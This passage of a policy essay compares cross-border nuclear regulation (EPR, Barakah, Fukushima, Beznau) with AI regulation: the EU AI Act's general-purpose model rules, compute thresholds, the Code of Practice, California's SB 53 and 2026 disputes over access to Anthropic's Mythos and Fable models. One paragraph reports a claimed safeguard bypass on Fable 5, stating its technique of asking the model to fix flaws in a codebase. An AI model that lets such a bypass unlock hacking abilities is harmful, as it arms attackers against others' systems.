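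On 2 November 2009 the three regulators issued a joint statement, published by ASN as *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (2009). It objected to the "very high degree of complex interconnectivity" between control and safety systems. The companies had already agreed to change the architecture. Each company would still answer to its own regulator, and the solutions could differ in detail as long as they were equally safe. World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems* reported Areva's reply that nobody had questioned the actual safety of the EPR.

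The statement didn't change any law, but it must have made it harder for Areva to present the Finnish objections as one small country's peculiar demands. Other buyers could also use it to work out what to ask about, including China, where construction of two EPRs was just beginning.

Regulators did much of the groundwork in the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP), where those reviewing the same reactor share information. Its specialists on the EPR's control systems had met periodically since January 2008 to share their progress, the problems they had found, and their guidance and decisions. Where they agreed, they wrote a common position, which each regulator could support, oppose or leave alone. The programme issues no licences, so each country still makes its own licensing decision.

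MDEP's *Common Positions on the EPR Instrumentation and Controls Design* (2020) records that regulators first thought the EPR was a single design, but found early on that the Finnish, French, British and Chinese versions differed. For example, they had different backup systems and different safety rankings for the same equipment. A regulator that accepted a foreign approval could therefore have approved a design the foreign regulator had never seen. Britain's medicines regulator guards against this by requiring that the product be the same one the foreign authority assessed, but that is easier to check for a medicine than for a reactor.

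Regulators could also use the differences to bargain. HSE pointed out that the Finnish version had a hardware backup for its computerised protection that the British version lacked. It reasoned that if Areva could provide the backup in Finland, doing so in Britain was reasonably practicable. Areva later agreed to an independent, hardwired backup for Britain. At Flamanville, ASN instead required EDF to duplicate some of SPPA-T2000's protection functions on Teleperm XS.

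More equipment is not always safer, though. The regulators foresaw the danger of complexity but struggled to specify how much was too much. MDEP's specialists cautioned that faults affecting several safety systems at once had mostly come from mistakes in maintenance and calibration, and that every extra system needs maintaining. They also found that hardly any regulations or standards dealt directly with complexity, because nobody had defined it objectively. They referred the question to a wider group, which published guidance on simplicity in 2013, more than three years after the joint statement.

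MDEP depends on several countries reviewing the same design at once. The United States and Canada left the group when their EPR reviews stopped. Members also need enough expertise to contribute, which a country new to nuclear power may lack.

### The Emirati regulator and the Korean reference plant

The United Arab Emirates was such a country. Areva was in one of the groups bidding to build its first reactors when the joint statement appeared, according to The Electricity Forum's *Shadow cast over Areva's EPR nuclear reactor*. In December 2009 the Emirates chose a Korean consortium instead. The Korean bid was much cheaper, so the argument over control systems may have made no difference.

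The Emirates had set up its Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR) only that year, and it hired experienced people from abroad. Its first director general, William Travers, had run the staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and many of his specialists came from other countries' nuclear programmes.

FANR could also use the Korean safety evaluation of the reactor, a Korean model called the APR1400, as a starting point. The Korean authorities had already reviewed a *reference plant* in Korea, Shin-Kori 3 and 4, and licensed its construction. FANR could therefore concentrate on what would be different at Barakah, on the Gulf coast, where the seawater that cools the plant is much warmer and the air carries dust and sand. It licensed construction of the first two reactors in July 2012.

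Four months later Korea's nuclear operator disclosed that suppliers had forged quality certificates for thousands of parts in its reactors. In May 2013, after a tip-off, the Korean regulator announced that test results for safety-related control cables had also been forged. Cables for Shin-Kori 3 and 4 then failed new tests, and replacing them delayed the reference plant.

As with heparin, an earlier approval gave little protection against suppliers who cheated, and the regulator closest to them had also missed the fraud. FANR could have repeated every Korean calculation without finding the forgeries. A buyer has to inspect factories and test parts independently, and it needs its own staff for this even if it accepts the foreign design review in full.

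The delay also affected what the Emirates could learn from Korea. A reference plant is meant to run first, so that its operators discover the early problems and the buyer's staff can train on a working reactor. Shin-Kori 3 did not enter commercial operation until December 2016. But Barakah also fell behind schedule, and by the time FANR licensed Barakah's first reactor to operate, in February 2020, the regulator had more than three years of Korean experience to consider.

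### Fukushima and its American layout

Japan had been running reactors for decades when the tsunami of 11 March 2011 struck Fukushima Daiichi. The American company General Electric had supplied the plant's first reactor, which started up in 1971. A common explanation of the disaster is that the plant inherited an American layout, with emergency generators and electrical equipment low in the turbine buildings. This layout protects the equipment from tornadoes, a bigger worry than tsunamis in most of the United States, but leaves it vulnerable to flooding by seawater.

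The flooding fits that explanation. NAIIC's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), commissioned by Japan's parliament, describes the damage. The main buildings stood 10 metres above sea level, and the water reached about 14 metres. It destroyed the emergency diesel generators, the seawater pumps used for cooling, and the electrical wiring. Units 1, 2 and 4 lost even their battery power. One emergency generator, at Unit 6, kept working; it was air-cooled and so did not need the seawater pumps.

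But the height of the ground was a Japanese decision. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had cut the site down from a bluff about 35 metres high. Another utility, Tohoku Electric, built its Onagawa plant nearly 15 metres above the sea on the same coast. Onagawa has the same general type of reactor and was closer to the earthquake, but its reactors shut down safely. Japanese engineers also repeated the American arrangement when Toshiba and Hitachi built some of the later reactors at Fukushima Daiichi.

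An importer's inexperience could excuse a poor layout in the 1960s, but not the failure to correct it over the next forty years. NAIIC found that the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), the main regulator, also knew that TEPCO had done nothing to reduce the danger. NISA let TEPCO decide when to strengthen its plant to meet new earthquake guidelines, and TEPCO had completed none of the required work on Units 1 to 3 by the time of the accident.

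The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the disaster "Made in Japan" and blamed habits of obedience and insularity in Japanese culture. In its formal conclusions, the commission put more weight on collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. Collusion is the more convincing explanation, since Onagawa's managers were Japanese too. NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, so Japan had a conflict of interest that people usually associate with countries that develop a technology.

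### What Japan did with American advice on losing power

American regulators had been more worried than Japanese regulators about a *station blackout*, in which a plant loses both its outside electricity and its emergency generators. In 1988 the NRC began requiring every American plant to show that it could survive a blackout for a specified time. In 1990 Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, which advised the government, endorsed a guideline that ruled out any need to consider a long loss of power.

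A working group later reconsidered the question. The Japan Times' *Watchdog let utilities justify omitting nuclear plant power supply safety steps* (2012) reports that in October 1992 the commission's secretariat asked the utilities to "write a composition" on why no such measures were needed. The working group included a text by TEPCO in its report, and the commission introduced no new measures. The officials were in the same country as the utilities and in close contact with them, but they made the mistake of letting the companies write the regulator's argument.

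After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for aircraft crashes. Asahi Shimbun's *NISA kept U.S. plans for nuke plant failure to itself* describes guidance from 2006 on one part of that order, known as B.5.b. To keep a reactor cool after a total loss of power, plants had to store portable batteries and compressed air, write instructions for working vent valves and cooling systems by hand, and train their staff to follow them.

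NISA sent staff to the United States in 2006 and 2008, where the NRC briefed them in detail. NISA considered how to apply the measures in Japan but did not tell the power companies about them, because it did not regard a total power failure as an imminent threat. When Fukushima lost all power, staff there lost time working out how to open the vent valves. A TEPCO official told the newspaper that with full preparation "we would have not needed to discuss how to open vent valves".

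The official had an interest in blaming the regulator, and TEPCO did not need American guidance to see that its generators could flood. But Bill Borchardt, a senior NRC official, also said that the measures could have been applied at Fukushima. Secrecy may have made them harder to pass on, since the United States had not published them and NISA, at Washington's request, still would not give details after the accident. Even so, NISA could surely have told its utilities to buy batteries without revealing anything about American security.

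On station blackout, the American regulator was ahead of the Japanese one in 1990 and again in 2006. Distance does not explain the gap, because Japan received the information and, in the second case, a personal briefing. The Americans had written a rule about what a plant must be able to do after losing power, whatever the cause. They had not predicted a tsunami at Fukushima and, as with the Spanish capital rule for conduits, the regulator did not have to guess which disaster would come first.

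### Beznau and Three Mile Island

When something goes wrong at an exported reactor, the regulator in the country that designed it can be far from the event. The Beznau plant in Switzerland used a reactor from the American company Westinghouse. On 20 August 1974 one of its turbines shut down, and the system that should have disposed of the surplus steam failed. Pressure rose, the reactor shut down, and relief valves opened on the *pressuriser*, the tank that controls the pressure of the cooling water. One valve then stuck open and let the water escape.

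The instrument readings were misleading. As the pressure fell, some of the remaining water boiled, and steam formed in the pipes leading from the reactor. Yet the water level in the pressuriser appeared very high, and was off the top of the scale for three to five minutes. An operator closed off the stuck valve, and the plant was under control about ten minutes after the turbine had stopped.

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators saw a high water level in the pressuriser, concluded that the reactor had too much water, and cut back the emergency cooling. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted.

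Westinghouse wrote a report on the Beznau incident within two weeks but treated it as proprietary. In *Additional Precursor Event*, a memorandum from the NRC's inquiry into Three Mile Island, Lanning (1979) says that the Swiss incident could have given some insight into how the level indicator would behave. He suggested finding out whether Westinghouse had ever reported the incident to the NRC or to its customers, and whether any rule required it to. According to the official inquiries, the report did not reach the NRC before the accident. The agency sent the report, by then five years old, to every American reactor operator on 25 September 1979 with a covering letter, *Transmittal of Reports Regarding Foreign Reactor Operating Experiences* (Ross, 1979).

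The NRC was the regulator closest to the designer, but the better evidence was in the country where the product had gone wrong, as with thalidomide.

The failure had causes besides the missing report. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant built by the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators misread the water level and reduced the emergency cooling, as those at Three Mile Island later did, but the reactor was at low power and they found the valve in time. The NRC and the manufacturer knew about the accident, and some of their staff saw the danger, but no clear warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Since the NRC did not spread the lesson from Ohio, it might not have spread one from Switzerland either.

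### How countries report incidents to each other

In the early 1980s the Nuclear Energy Agency, a group of mostly rich countries, and the International Atomic Energy Agency built a system for sharing such lessons. Each member country appoints a coordinator, who reports events that might matter elsewhere, explaining what happened, why, and what others could learn. Regulators and operators in the other countries can read the reports, but the public cannot, which is meant to encourage frankness. The two agencies also publish summaries of patterns they find across the reports.

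Under this system, Switzerland could have reported Beznau directly, without waiting for Westinghouse to tell anyone. But countries decide for themselves which events to report, so an incident that seems minor at home may never be reported, and no one has to act on the reports that are sent. A separate treaty, adopted after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, requires a country to notify others quickly of an accident that could spread radiation across borders. The treaty helps those countries protect people once an accident has begun, but it would not apply to a near miss like Beznau.

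Japan's experience shows that a foreign incident can help a regulator foresee an accident without ensuring that it is prevented. In December 2004, the Indian Ocean tsunami flooded a pump house at the Madras nuclear plant in India, which shut down safely. Japanese officials and utilities knew of the event, and it helped prompt the study of flooding that they began in 2006. They learned from the study that seawater could cut off all power at Fukushima Daiichi, five years before this happened in 2011.

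## The EU AI Act: writing rules for models built elsewhere

Like Japan's nuclear regulators, the European Union's lawmakers had an early warning. In August 2021, more than fifteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, researchers told the European Commission that its proposed AI Act did not make clear who was responsible for AI models that can do many different jobs. The drafts suggest that the Commission had left such models out for a reason other than distance, although most of the leading developers were American.

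### A law about intended purposes

The European Commission published its proposal, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), on 21 April 2021. It covered prohibited practices, high-risk systems, and transparency for systems such as chatbots and emotion recognition. It contained no rules for models like GPT-3, a language model that could translate, answer questions and write simple computer code. OpenAI had described GPT-3 almost a year before the proposal, and companies were already building products on it.

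The proposal's system for checking AI products came from EU product safety law, as *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) explains. It worked in three steps:

1. The provider states what its system is for, which the law calls its *intended purpose*.
2. If that purpose is on a list of high-risk uses, in areas such as recruitment, credit and policing, the system counts as high-risk.
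3. The provider of a high-risk system must test it, document it and show that it meets the requirements before selling it.

This approach suits a program that looks for skin cancer in photographs. GPT-3 had no particular purpose, so the second step would not affect it. A small company that adapted it to screen job applicants would then have to certify a model it had not built and could not inspect. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) compares this to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

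The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) reports that the Commission had appointed 52 experts, tried out a checklist with more than 350 organisations and received over 1,250 comments on an earlier policy paper. The assessment called AI a "general-purpose technology", but in the economists' sense of an invention with many applications, such as electricity. A footnote added that most AI systems were still rule-based, meaning that they followed instructions people had written. That may well have been true in 2021, but it was a poor guide to the systems people would be using by the time the law applied.

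### Who warned of the gap

The earliest warnings came in response to the Commission's consultation. One was the *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, dated 4 August 2021, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology. The institute used GPT-3's tendency to associate Muslims with violence as an example, according to *Literature note on Future of Life*.

Six days later, in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation*, Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021) named GPT-3 and MuZero, a game-playing system from Google's DeepMind, and pointed out that the proposal left it unclear whether the original developer or the company adapting a model had to meet the requirements. They urged the Commission to settle this "now, before these systems become more dominant in the market". They also saw that updating the high-risk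 list would not solve the problem, because the Commission could add new uses only within eight existing areas. All six worked at universities, in Cambridge and Valencia, and they could make their argument using only public information about the models.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, took up the question that autumn and initially made the gap explicit in its draft. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a compromise text of 29 November, said that general-purpose AI (GPAI) systems had no intended purpose and that selling or using one should not trigger any of the law's requirements. The accompanying explanation, reproduced in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), listed what such systems could do, from answering questions to generating video. The officials who wrote the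 text therefore knew the systems existed and roughly what they were capable of, but left them out because the law regulated purposes.

France took over the Council's presidency in January 2022 and reversed the exclusion of general-purpose systems. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) reports that the new text of 13 May applied some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that other companies might put to high-risk uses. The wording in Council of the EU (2022) would also require the developers of these systems to cooperate with the companies that built products on them.

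The same month, the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) did address distance. It argued that European companies were building mainly American systems into their products and could not understand the full range of risks, so the developers, who could, should have the duty to look for misuse. The institute wanted an outside body to assess each general-purpose system before it went on sale, which the final law does not require. In October ten civil society groups signed a letter asking for duties on developers, according to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022).

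The United States, where the developers were based, also had no rules for such models in April 2021. Its first national measure, an executive order, came in October 2023. Distance is therefore a weak explanation for the EU's lack of rules.

It is easier to argue that Europe underestimated how fast the models would improve, but the evidence on that was public too. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, and colleagues at OpenAI published measurements showing that language models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power.

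### From ChatGPT to a threshold

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the Council had already been arguing about general-purpose systems for a year. It adopted its negotiating position six days later. Under this position, general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses would have to meet the high-risk requirements, which the Commission could adapt for them. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) describes both this position and the European Parliament's, which created a separate category called the "foundation model". The Parliament voted on its text in June 2023, according to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024).

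ChatGPT probably changed the politics more than it informed the drafters. A note from the Council of the EU shows that negotiators put foundation models on the agenda of their fourth round of talks in autumn 2023. According to a later Council note, national authorities could police ordinary AI systems, but rules for models needed a central enforcer, the new AI Office. In November, France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation of foundation models instead. France had a domestic developer to protect in Mistral, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha, though neither company was at the frontier. The negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 9 December. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes it as putting general-purpose models on a parallel track to the risk classes.

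The final Act of 2024 gives every provider of a general-purpose model basic duties such as documenting the model and summarising its training data. Providers of models with *systemic risk* must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

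A common approximation for a language model's training compute is six operations for each parameter and each *token*, a piece of text about the length of a short word. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³

That is about a thirtieth of the threshold, so the model behind the 2021 warnings would have escaped the stricter class.

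A compute threshold is practical because a developer can calculate the figure before training finishes, and nobody has to agree on what makes a model dangerous. But compute becomes a worse measure of capability as developers improve a model after its main training. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research in which most such improvements raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. After fine-tuning, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations could therefore perform on a test like one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶, while its official total would rise only to about 3.03 × 10²⁵.

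The Act lets a provider above the compute threshold argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and it lets the Commission change the threshold or designate a model that used less compute. The definition of "general-purpose" is less flexible. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) examines an American model that designs proteins and might lower the barriers to making biological weapons. It finds that ambiguities in the Act and a narrow reading in the Commission's guidelines apparently keep the model out of the stricter class. The drafters foresaw that AI might help someone make such weapons, but the class of models they specified leaves out some of those most relevant to that risk.

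### Foreign companies and the Code of Practice

The Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks but leaves most of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signatories must look for a range of risks and always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Each signatory writes a safety framework that sets levels of risk and explains which it will accept. For each new model, it tests for the risks, compares the results with those levels, adds safeguards and sends the AI Office a report.

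Much of the approach in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI came from abroad. Anthropic published a policy linking safeguards to levels of capability in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own. Independent experts, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired the drafting of the code, and about a thousand people and organisations took part. Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs.

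The case for involving the companies is that few others knew how to do the work. Unlike the Commission, they had run dangerous-capability tests on frontier models. Of the documents Schwab and colleagues collected, only the Code and one from Britain's AI Security Institute name *human uplift testing*, which measures how much more people can do with a model than without it. The Commission still buys foreign expertise. The American evaluator METR has a contract to help the AI Office develop methods for assessing loss of control.

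In 2021, Clarke and colleagues warned that if a company knew its medical adviser was less accurate for one group of patients, it could press for a measure of fairness that hid the problem, and regulators might adopt it without noticing. They recommended letting civil society attend the meetings. Civil society did take part in drafting the Code, but the final list of four systemic risks omits large-scale discrimination, which early drafts had included.

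Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that the Code still lets providers decide what is relevant and how much to justify. For example, when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task. That choice is hardly self-serving, since it makes the model look more dangerous, but it shows how much a test result can depend on a judgment that the AI Office did not make.

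Capture in the strict sense would mean that the companies got what they wanted, and the signatures are mixed evidence of that. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the safety chapter. No major Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories. The Code looks more like a written version of what the more cautious American companies already do, set down so that an outsider can check it. This is useful for a host regulator, but it leaves the Code weakest on risks that the companies have not thought about or would prefer not to measure.

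The Code's legal force is also limited. Martino Lena writes that signing it creates a presumption of compliance with the Act. But Schwab and colleagues argue that providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, while only official European standards create a presumption, and none yet exists for general-purpose models. A 2026 amendment also removed the Commission's power to make a code generally valid. A company that has not signed must still obey the Act, which the Commission has been able to enforce against model providers since 2 August 2026.

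### California's higher threshold

California is home to many of the developers it regulates. Its governor signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, more than a year after the EU Act became law. The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the European threshold, and counts the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward that total. The strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. South Korea uses the same compute threshold together with its tests of whether a model is state of the art and how severe its risks are.

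| Model | European Union | California | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, about 3 × 10²³ operations | Basic duties only | Not a frontier model | Below the threshold |
| State-of-the-art model, 5 × 10²⁵ | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Not a frontier model | Below the threshold |
| State-of-the-art model, 2 × 10²⁶, developer's revenue over $500 million | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Frontier model with all duties | In the class if its effects could be severe |
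| The same model from a smaller developer | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Frontier model with lighter duties | In the class if its effects could be severe |

The Claude models that Kaplan reported as below 10²⁶ operations probably used more than 10²⁵. If so, they belong in the second row, provided Kaplan counted compute as Californian law does. Under that law, a company becomes a "frontier developer" by training one model above 10²⁶, but it must publish safety reports and report incidents only for models above that threshold.

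California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had foreseen this kind of problem when he vetoed an earlier bill in September 2024. One of his reasons was that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. The law he signed a year later used the same threshold for training operations as the vetoed bill.

In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado traces the threshold of 10²⁶ operations to the US executive order of October 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. New York and Illinois have since adopted it. European negotiators settled on 10²⁵ less than two months after the order, probably because they wanted the law to cover models already on sale. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. On this evidence the lower European threshold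 has aged better, but its drafters may not have known more about training efficiency than the Americans did.

A low threshold also has a drawback. Maldonado, writing for a think tank that generally favours light regulation, objects that fixed thresholds will impose audits and paperwork on more and more models that pose no catastrophic risk. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and the European threshold, which is lower, would cover even more. Those projections may be too high, since Kaplan also said that outsiders had typically overestimated how much compute Claude models used. Maldonado prefers a definition that changes as the most advanced models improve. The EU Act's numerical threshold already rests on such a definition, whereas California's law requires only an annual review.

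Kaplan's remark about overestimates also matters for regulators far from the developers, because an official who relied on public estimates could easily misjudge which models a threshold covers. The EU Act deals with this by requiring a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets, or will meet, the test for systemic risk. Through these notifications, a regulator in Brussels can get a figure that even researchers in San Francisco have to guess.

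### What twenty jurisdictions have written

The European Union is unusual among host regulators in placing binding duties on model developers. Schwab and colleagues compiled a catalogue of twenty jurisdictions by searching each one's laws, official guidance, strategies and bills between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They looked for provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. An AI model suggested many of the classifications, and a researcher checked each against the original text. When a completed search found nothing on one of these subjects, they recorded an absence.

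The paper found 382 provisions in 101 documents, and 205 absences. The EU had 26 of the 85 binding provisions and Brazil had 18, together more than half.

Few of the duties reach the companies that train models:

- **Risk assessment.** Public authorities bear 46% of the duties, and fewer than a third of the provisions apply before a model's release.
- **Evaluation.** Of 136 provisions, six are binding. The detailed findings identify two of these, in the EU and South Korea, that oblige a model's developer to evaluate it, although the paper's summary counts only the EU's.
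- **Prohibitions.** Ninety forbid a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. A regulator can test for a capability before release, but it can usually act against a use only after someone has misused the model.
- **Incident reporting.** Outside the EU, no model provider has a binding duty to report serious incidents.

The EU and South Korea are host regulators, and both have put binding duties on foreign companies. Distance therefore does not always prevent regulators from reaching developers, although this pattern is roughly what one would expect if it did. Schwab and colleagues suggest that governments have mostly relied on institutions they already had, such as financial supervisors, which have power over firms that use AI. Of the 144 bodies they identified, 113 existed before AI became part of their work.

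The two explanations overlap, since these institutions have power over users rather than developers partly because the developers are abroad. Separating them would require applying the same method to the United States and China, which the study leaves out. The study also took its categories partly from the EU Act, which helps the EU score well, and it records the content of rules without measuring whether anyone follows them. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", though none of Japan's provisions is binding.

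California offers a partial comparison. Its law names the office to which developers must report a critical incident, normally gives them 15 days to do so, and backs the duty with fines for large developers. Almost no host jurisdiction outside the EU has all of these provisions for any AI incident. This is some evidence that being near developers makes it easier to write rules for them, but California's law has the same three gaps in reporting as the host jurisdictions. In August 2026, the United States had fewer binding national rules on frontier models than the EU. Congress had only a draft bill, and the government's new process for reviewing models before release was based on an executive order.

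## The Mythos models and Europe's limited access in 2026

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the EU AI Act already placed duties on companies selling advanced models in Europe, but the Commission could not enforce them until August. Anthropic was not selling Mythos Preview in any case, and gave access only to organisations it had chosen. It said the model could find security flaws in software better than most people, but most European officials had to judge the danger without using it. British officials, although also foreign to Anthropic, had tested the model within weeks.

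### Who could use Mythos Preview

Anthropic called its programme Project Glasswing. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, Anthropic gave the preview to twelve American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and to forty other unnamed organisations. They were meant to fix weaknesses in their software before anyone released such a model widely.

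Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about their contact with Anthropic. Only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was in talks. It had learned something about how Mythos worked but could not test it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would not comment. The AI Office was in touch with Anthropic under the Code of Practice, but the Commission did not tell Politico whether they had discussed Mythos.

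*Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that by 11 May the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without getting access. The company had also declined to attend a European Parliament hearing on 6 May, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. According to LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, George Osborne, the former British chancellor who runs OpenAI's work with governments, offered the Commission a model that could find and exploit software flaws. The plan included security briefings from OpenAI's engineers. OpenAI had a commercial interest in looking more cooperative than its rival, but the offer still meant that EU officials might be able to test a comparable model.

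Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* says that Anthropic offered ENISA access to the model after a meeting with Commission officials in San Francisco on 29 May. ENISA could not start using it until the EU had set up a secure way to do so. A source told Agence Europe that the two sides were still working out terms. Within two weeks, the American government had barred Anthropic from carrying out the offer without its permission.

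### The American export directive

In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to approved partners only and Fable 5, a version with safeguards against misuse, to the general public. On 12 June, the company received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees.

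Anthropic had no quick way to block users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, Americans included.

The department reportedly acted after another American company warned officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards, which could give users the model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes how serious this was. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It also said that, in a demonstration it reviewed, the technique found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government published no criteria for its decision,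 so outsiders could not easily check either side's case.

Access to Fable 5 before its release did not give even the developer's home government a settled view of the model. In the weeks before the launch on 9 June, Anthropic worked with the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers to look for ways around the safeguards. Three days after the launch, the American government effectively had the model withdrawn. Either the testing had missed something or officials had changed their minds about how much risk to accept.

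The legal basis was also new. Between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had published three opinions that led companies to conclude that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department control such access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked a court to strike down the directive.

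On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners, and Mythos 5 became available again to a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, about three weeks after the directive (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Under the government's conditions, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity to the American government. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the restrictions. Free Press Journal reported that Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which international partners could have Mythos 5. ENISA's access therefore depended partly on Washington even after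 the directive ended.

### Security reasons and European objections

Anthropic argued for restricting Mythos because a tool for finding software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, so defenders should have it first. The US government went further and in the spring opposed any widening of access. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, suggested to Schaefer that Anthropic might also want only the best outside testers, with minimal bureaucracy and risk of leaks. He called the EU AI Office "an unknown quantity" and said the British institute had a proven record.

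Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, objected that Europe could not claim strategic autonomy "if Washington decides which AI models we are allowed to see". Bengio, one of the Code of Practice's chairs, worried that companies rather than regulators were choosing how to handle the risks. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that, after the June directive, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

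Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, raised a more practical problem. European banks depend on old software and on each other, so a flaw at one bank could disrupt the others. Leading American banks could already use Mythos to look for such flaws, but European banks could not.

Security is a stronger reason not to give Mythos to dozens of European banks than to stop one public agency from testing it under tight security, because every additional user is another possible source of leaks. But a public agency's test would do little to help the banks, which need to search their own systems. The EU also lacked secure arrangements in June, which gave Anthropic some reason to be cautious about giving access even to ENISA.

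### The Commission's powers from 2 August

The enforcement powers that the Commission gained in August apply wherever a provider is based. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and restrict its sale in the EU. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and refusing a request for information is itself grounds for a fine.

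An implementing regulation in force since 10 August, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, covers the technical means by which a company must give access to its model. It also lets the Commission, which has few experts of its own, appoint independent ones for an evaluation.

The EU has few staff overseeing AI models, though the number depends on who is counted. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in late July. In June, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had told the European Parliament that the AI Office employed more than 140 people. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that more than 40 of them worked in its safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. The Decoder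 attributes the difficulty in recruiting to fixed pay scales and a hiring process so long that candidates took other jobs. The British institute, by contrast, can pay more than normal civil service rates.

A panel of independent scientists can also help. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that if a majority of the panel's members vote to send the AI Office an alert about a model, the Commission can request information or start an evaluation. Most members are academics with other jobs, so the panel is better placed to point out a danger than to run weeks of tests.

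The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in Europe, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission had asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she did not name the developers.

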